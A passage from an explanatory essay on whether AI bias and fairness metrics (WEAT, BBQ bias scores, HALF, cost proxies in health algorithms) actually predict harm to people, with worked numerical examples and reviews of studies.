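The same metric reading can mean very different amounts of harm. If 2,000 tickets a month contain wording that confuses the assistant, the further 7-point loss causes 140 more wrong answers. Perhaps 100 of those customers phone and spend ten minutes each fixing the problem, while the other 40 never notice and lose $30 each. The harm is then 1,000 minutes and $1,200 a month. If only 100 tickets contain such wording, the same loss causes seven more wrong answers.

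Each link in the chain also adds doubt. If each of the five links is 80% likely to hold, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about a third. Paired comparisons and randomised tests can settle whether the first two links hold. The third link, construct validity, needs other evidence, as does the fourth. Researchers who study social bias in language models have collected a good deal of this evidence.

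### Biased word associations and biased applications

Older language software represented each word by a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) looks for stereotypes in these numbers, such as a link between men and certain jobs:

Association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

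WEAT = total association of stereotypically male jobs − total association of stereotypically female jobs

If "physician" has an average similarity of 0.30 to male words and 0.20 to female words, its association is the difference, +0.10. If "secretary" has similarities of 0.15 and 0.30, its association is −0.15. With one job on each side, WEAT is the first association minus the second, or 0.25. A WEAT of zero would mean the two jobs had the same association. Researchers usually divide the result by the spread of the associations.

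Many researchers tried to lower such scores because they assumed applications would then treat people more fairly. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They raised or lowered the bias in embeddings, built two kinds of application on each version, and compared each application's errors across groups. One kind identified whom a pronoun refers to, and the other detected hate speech.

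Across hundreds of models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT and bias in the application. On the pronoun task, the correlation was moderate for one common type of embedding and absent for another. In some conditions it was negative. They warned that researchers who relied on WEAT could concentrate on the wrong problem and feel "a false sense of security" about their progress.

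However, the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. One standard WEAT word list covers mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test covers jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) instead took the words for WEAT from the application's own test data. Across 45 versions of each type of embedding, WEAT's correlation with bias in the pronoun task was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. For hate speech, the correlation never exceeded 0.33, perhaps because a hateful word does not by itself make a message hate speech.

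Mismatched word lists therefore probably explain part of the earlier failure. But Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to create embeddings with different amounts of bias, which made a close relationship more likely. Even where WEAT was zero, the pronoun application did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. A developer who used WEAT instead of testing the application would have missed this difference.

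Later work on language models also found that the result depends on the test. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between internal bias and application bias disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the two measurements came from different datasets. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared internal measures with bias in classifying people's occupations from their biographies. Some measures tracked that bias closely, but CrowS-Pairs, a popular test of stereotypes, tracked it less closely. The comparison covered only five models, too few to rank the measures with confidence.

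### From associations to decisions

A stereotype that a model has learned may not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest high social status. For each surname, eight recent models first divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of school. They then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants' records differed only in the name.

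Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, by as much as 62 points, but their decisions hardly changed. For five models, the results ruled out an effect on decisions larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest associations, but elite surnames had almost no effect on its decisions.

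Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was only 0.20, but with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible. The near-zero effects on decisions are better evidence than the correlation. But they come from applications that contained relevant evidence about each person, and a model with less evidence might rely more on the name.

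The study also shows that a single comparison can be easy to misread. Qwen 3.7 Max gave applicants lower scores with a surname than the same applicants with no name, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones, so it was probably reacting to the presence of any name. The elite result alone would have looked like bias against the elite.

Other researchers have reported much closer links between associations and behaviour. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model linked a pronoun to a given occupation when the pronoun was male, first using the model's word probabilities and then its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 for each of four models.

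This shows that bias persisted in the same occupations, but not that its size stayed the same. If the bias for three occupations falls from 40, 20 and −10 points to 20, 10 and −5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every bias has halved. Llama 3 70B's average bias similarly fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when it answered questions directly. Both measurements also used the same sentences, so we can infer little from the result about decisions such as hiring.

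A better test of whether associations affect decisions is to change the associations and see whether the decisions change. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to give "women" and "men" more equal probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. The models then made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income in most settings. The extra training may have changed other things too, but the result is evidence that associations are relevant to decisions.

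Correlations can also be low because the measures are noisy. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation below 0.6 between bias in five models' written reasoning and bias in their answers. Another language model judged which reasoning was biased, and such judgements contain errors. If only 70% of the variation in each measure were real, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.56. All five models gave less biased answers when the researchers supplied unbiased reasoning in the prompt. Reasoning can therefore affect answers, even though its bias score is a poor substitute for testing the answers themselves.

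A simple test of bias may not show a team which model to choose. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short, artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. Among seven models, the least biased on the artificial tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other, so a team that needs a model to write bedtime stories can't rely even on a realistic test of a different task.

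### Weighting bias by severity

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tried to bring the last link, the amount of harm, into the score itself. They tested eight models on 12 datasets from nine areas of use. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3, education, recommendations and translation a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chat a weight of 1. Each dataset gives a fairness score from 0 to 1, and the total is:

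HALF = 100 × sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

A model that scores 0.5 on a medical test and 0.9 on a chat test would average 70 out of 100 without weights. HALF gives the medical test three times the weight of the chat test, so the model's HALF score would be 100 × (3 × 0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 4, or 60.

Fairness in one area did not carry over to others. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 on film recommendations but 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. Claude 4, the best model overall, scored 0.81 on a medical dataset and 0.28 on the legal one, so a company that wants to use a model in law would learn little from its medical score.

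The weights changed the ranking less than Mekky and colleagues report. Their printed unweighted totals do not match the averages of the individual scores. For example, Claude 4's 12 scores average 60.9, but the printed total is 76.3. Compared with a ranking by plain averages, the weighted ranking only swaps two pairs of neighbouring models.

The researchers acknowledge that the weights are also value judgements. A ratio of 3 to 1 treats a given loss of fairness in medicine as only three times as bad as the same loss in news summaries, and it does not account for how many people use each service. A hospital could do better by estimating how many patients a fault would affect and what would happen to them.

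### Models that look fair because they are incapable

On the legal dataset, the three Llama models had smaller differences between groups (1.3 to 1.7 points) than the commercial models (5.0 to 6.9 points), but they also scored much lower on the task (12% to 25%, compared with 46% to 60%). A model that gets most cases wrong for every group has less room to do worse for one of them.

Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call this problem vacuous neutrality. They tested nine small models on BBQ, a set of questions about pairs of people. Each question has three possible answers: the person who fits a stereotype, the other person, and "unknown". When the text does not say who is right, the correct answer is "unknown". The basic bias score is:

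Bias = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers except "unknown") − 1

Suppose a model guesses at random on 300 questions and gives each kind of answer 100 times. Its bias score is 2 × (100 ÷ 200) − 1, or zero, the same as a perfectly fair model's. A model that always chooses the first option would also score about zero if the options appear in a balanced order.

All nine models had bias scores within about 15 points of zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. The Qwen models were closest to zero, but were correct on only about 16% of the questions whose answer was "unknown". One of them chose the answer in the same position almost every time. Two Phi models combined low bias with high correctness, so low bias in a small model does not require low correctness.

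A team should always read a bias score alongside accuracy, because the gap between English and Spanish would be zero if the retailer's assistant closed no tickets.

### When the yardstick has the same fault

A capable model can also look fair because evaluators judge it against the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

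Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same risk score from the algorithm. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* explains that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so it looked fair when judged on cost.

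This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes the lower spending mainly to unequal access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An invented example shows how perfect predictions can produce this result. Suppose a clinic spends $5,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $3,500 on patients in group B, and offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost above $18,000:

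| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Extra care? | Cost in group B | Extra care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $20,000 | Yes | $14,000 | No |
| 5 | $25,000 | Yes | $17,500 | No |
| 6 | $30,000 | Yes | $21,000 | Yes |

Every prediction is correct, so the clinic finds no errors when it checks the predictions by group. Even with more patients, narrower groups and better statistics, it would still find none as long as it measured costs.

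The retailer could make the same mistake with closed tickets. Suppose it retrains the assistant until it closes 72% of tickets in both languages, which removes the gap. The retailer then surveys customers whose tickets were closed, and 90% of those who wrote in English say their problem was solved, compared with 60% of those who wrote in Spanish. So the assistant has solved 65% of all English tickets and 43% of all Spanish ones. The metric didn't show this difference because, like the primary objective, it counted customers who gave up as successes.

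Teams can guard against this by asking what they would ideally measure and how the available label differs from it for each group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* places a similar question at the design stage, before training. A small sample may be enough to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible outcomes using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data.

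A count of chronic conditions measures need better than cost does, but it also misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes their warning that the findings may not apply elsewhere. But their corrected version of the algorithm was fairer and more accurate, which supports their explanation that the choice of outcome caused much of the problem.

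### What practitioners need from a measure

People who evaluate AI products often reject published metrics because they doubt the third and fourth links. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. Representational harms include portraying a social group unfavourably, demeaning it, or failing to recognise that it exists. At most one or two of the 12 used any given published dataset or tool.

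All 12 considered whether a measure was valid and whether it was specific enough to their system. One had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Others needed tests for workplace conversations and could find only general ones. Half were uncomfortable using public test sets because a model might have trained on the answers.

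Participants also wanted results they could interpret and act on. One asked about a bias score, "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define the harm precisely before building a measure, and publish typical scores for comparison. These steps would help, but a typical score is not necessarily acceptable, so users would still need evidence about what happens to people at different scores.

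Participants had two habits that could leave harms undetected. Some gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it, but people are unlikely to develop a remedy for a harm that nobody measures. None reported rejecting a measure as unreliable, though an unreliable measure cannot establish even the first link. They may not have needed to, because most measures had already failed on other grounds.

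The interviews don't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and interviewed only one of them. They found the other interviewees through contacts and social media. People who had struggled with published measures may have been more willing to talk.

### Whether untidy code costs anyone anything

In code, erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. It matters if it slows later work or causes more faults. Experiments by Orlanski, Chapados and their colleagues offer little evidence of either effect so far, because lower erosion did not clearly lead to more correct programs.

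These experiments are a weak test of maintenance costs because no person had to maintain the code. A software company could get better evidence by recording faults and repair time in its own files for a year.

A study of whether complicated code causes more faults would have to compare files of similar length, because longer files have more places for faults. Suppose every long file has six faults and every short one has one, however complicated the code is. If 80 of 100 complicated files are long, but only 20 of 100 simple ones are, the complicated files average five faults and the simple ones two. A complexity metric would then seem to predict faults, but simplifying a file without shortening it would not prevent any.

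### Acting before anyone has shown harm

A team often has to decide while several links are uncertain. It can compare the expected harm with the cost of waiting:

Delay the release if chance of harm × size of harm > cost of delay

Suppose the retailer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the new assistant will cost customers $30,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so a $4,000 delay is worthwhile even though harm is unlikely. At that cost, the retailer should delay whenever the chance of harm is above about 13%. If a delay would cost $15,000, the retailer should release the assistant, perhaps to a few customers first.

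Delay can harm people, as when a hospital postpones a tool that finds cancers. Acting on a weak metric can also waste effort. Researchers spent years lowering WEAT scores, and many of those reductions may not have made any application fairer.

A metric that stays flat can be more dangerous, because it gives nobody a reason to look further. Suppose that 10 of a company's 200 releases are harmful. The table compares a metric that detects most harmful releases with one that is blind to the harm and flags a tenth of all releases for unrelated reasons:

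| | Useful metric | Blind metric |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases flagged | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless releases flagged | 19 of 190 | 19 of 190 |
| Chance that a flagged release is harmful | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that an unflagged release is harmful | 1.2% | 5% |

Most alarms are false even with the useful metric, but they identify releases that deserve a closer look. A flat reading from the blind metric leaves the risk unchanged at 5%. A team that mistakes the blind metric for the useful one will underestimate that risk by a factor of four, and may cancel other checks as a result.

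A team can test whether a metric detects a harm by causing that harm on purpose, away from real customers. For instance, a retailer could break ten copies of its assistant in different ways, such as making one promise refunds that the policy forbids and another ignore half of each Spanish message, then check whether the metric gets worse for each copy. If it detects eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is still 44% to 97%, and real faults may be subtler than planted ones. If it detects none, the retailer should stop treating an unchanged metric as evidence that the assistant is doing no harm.
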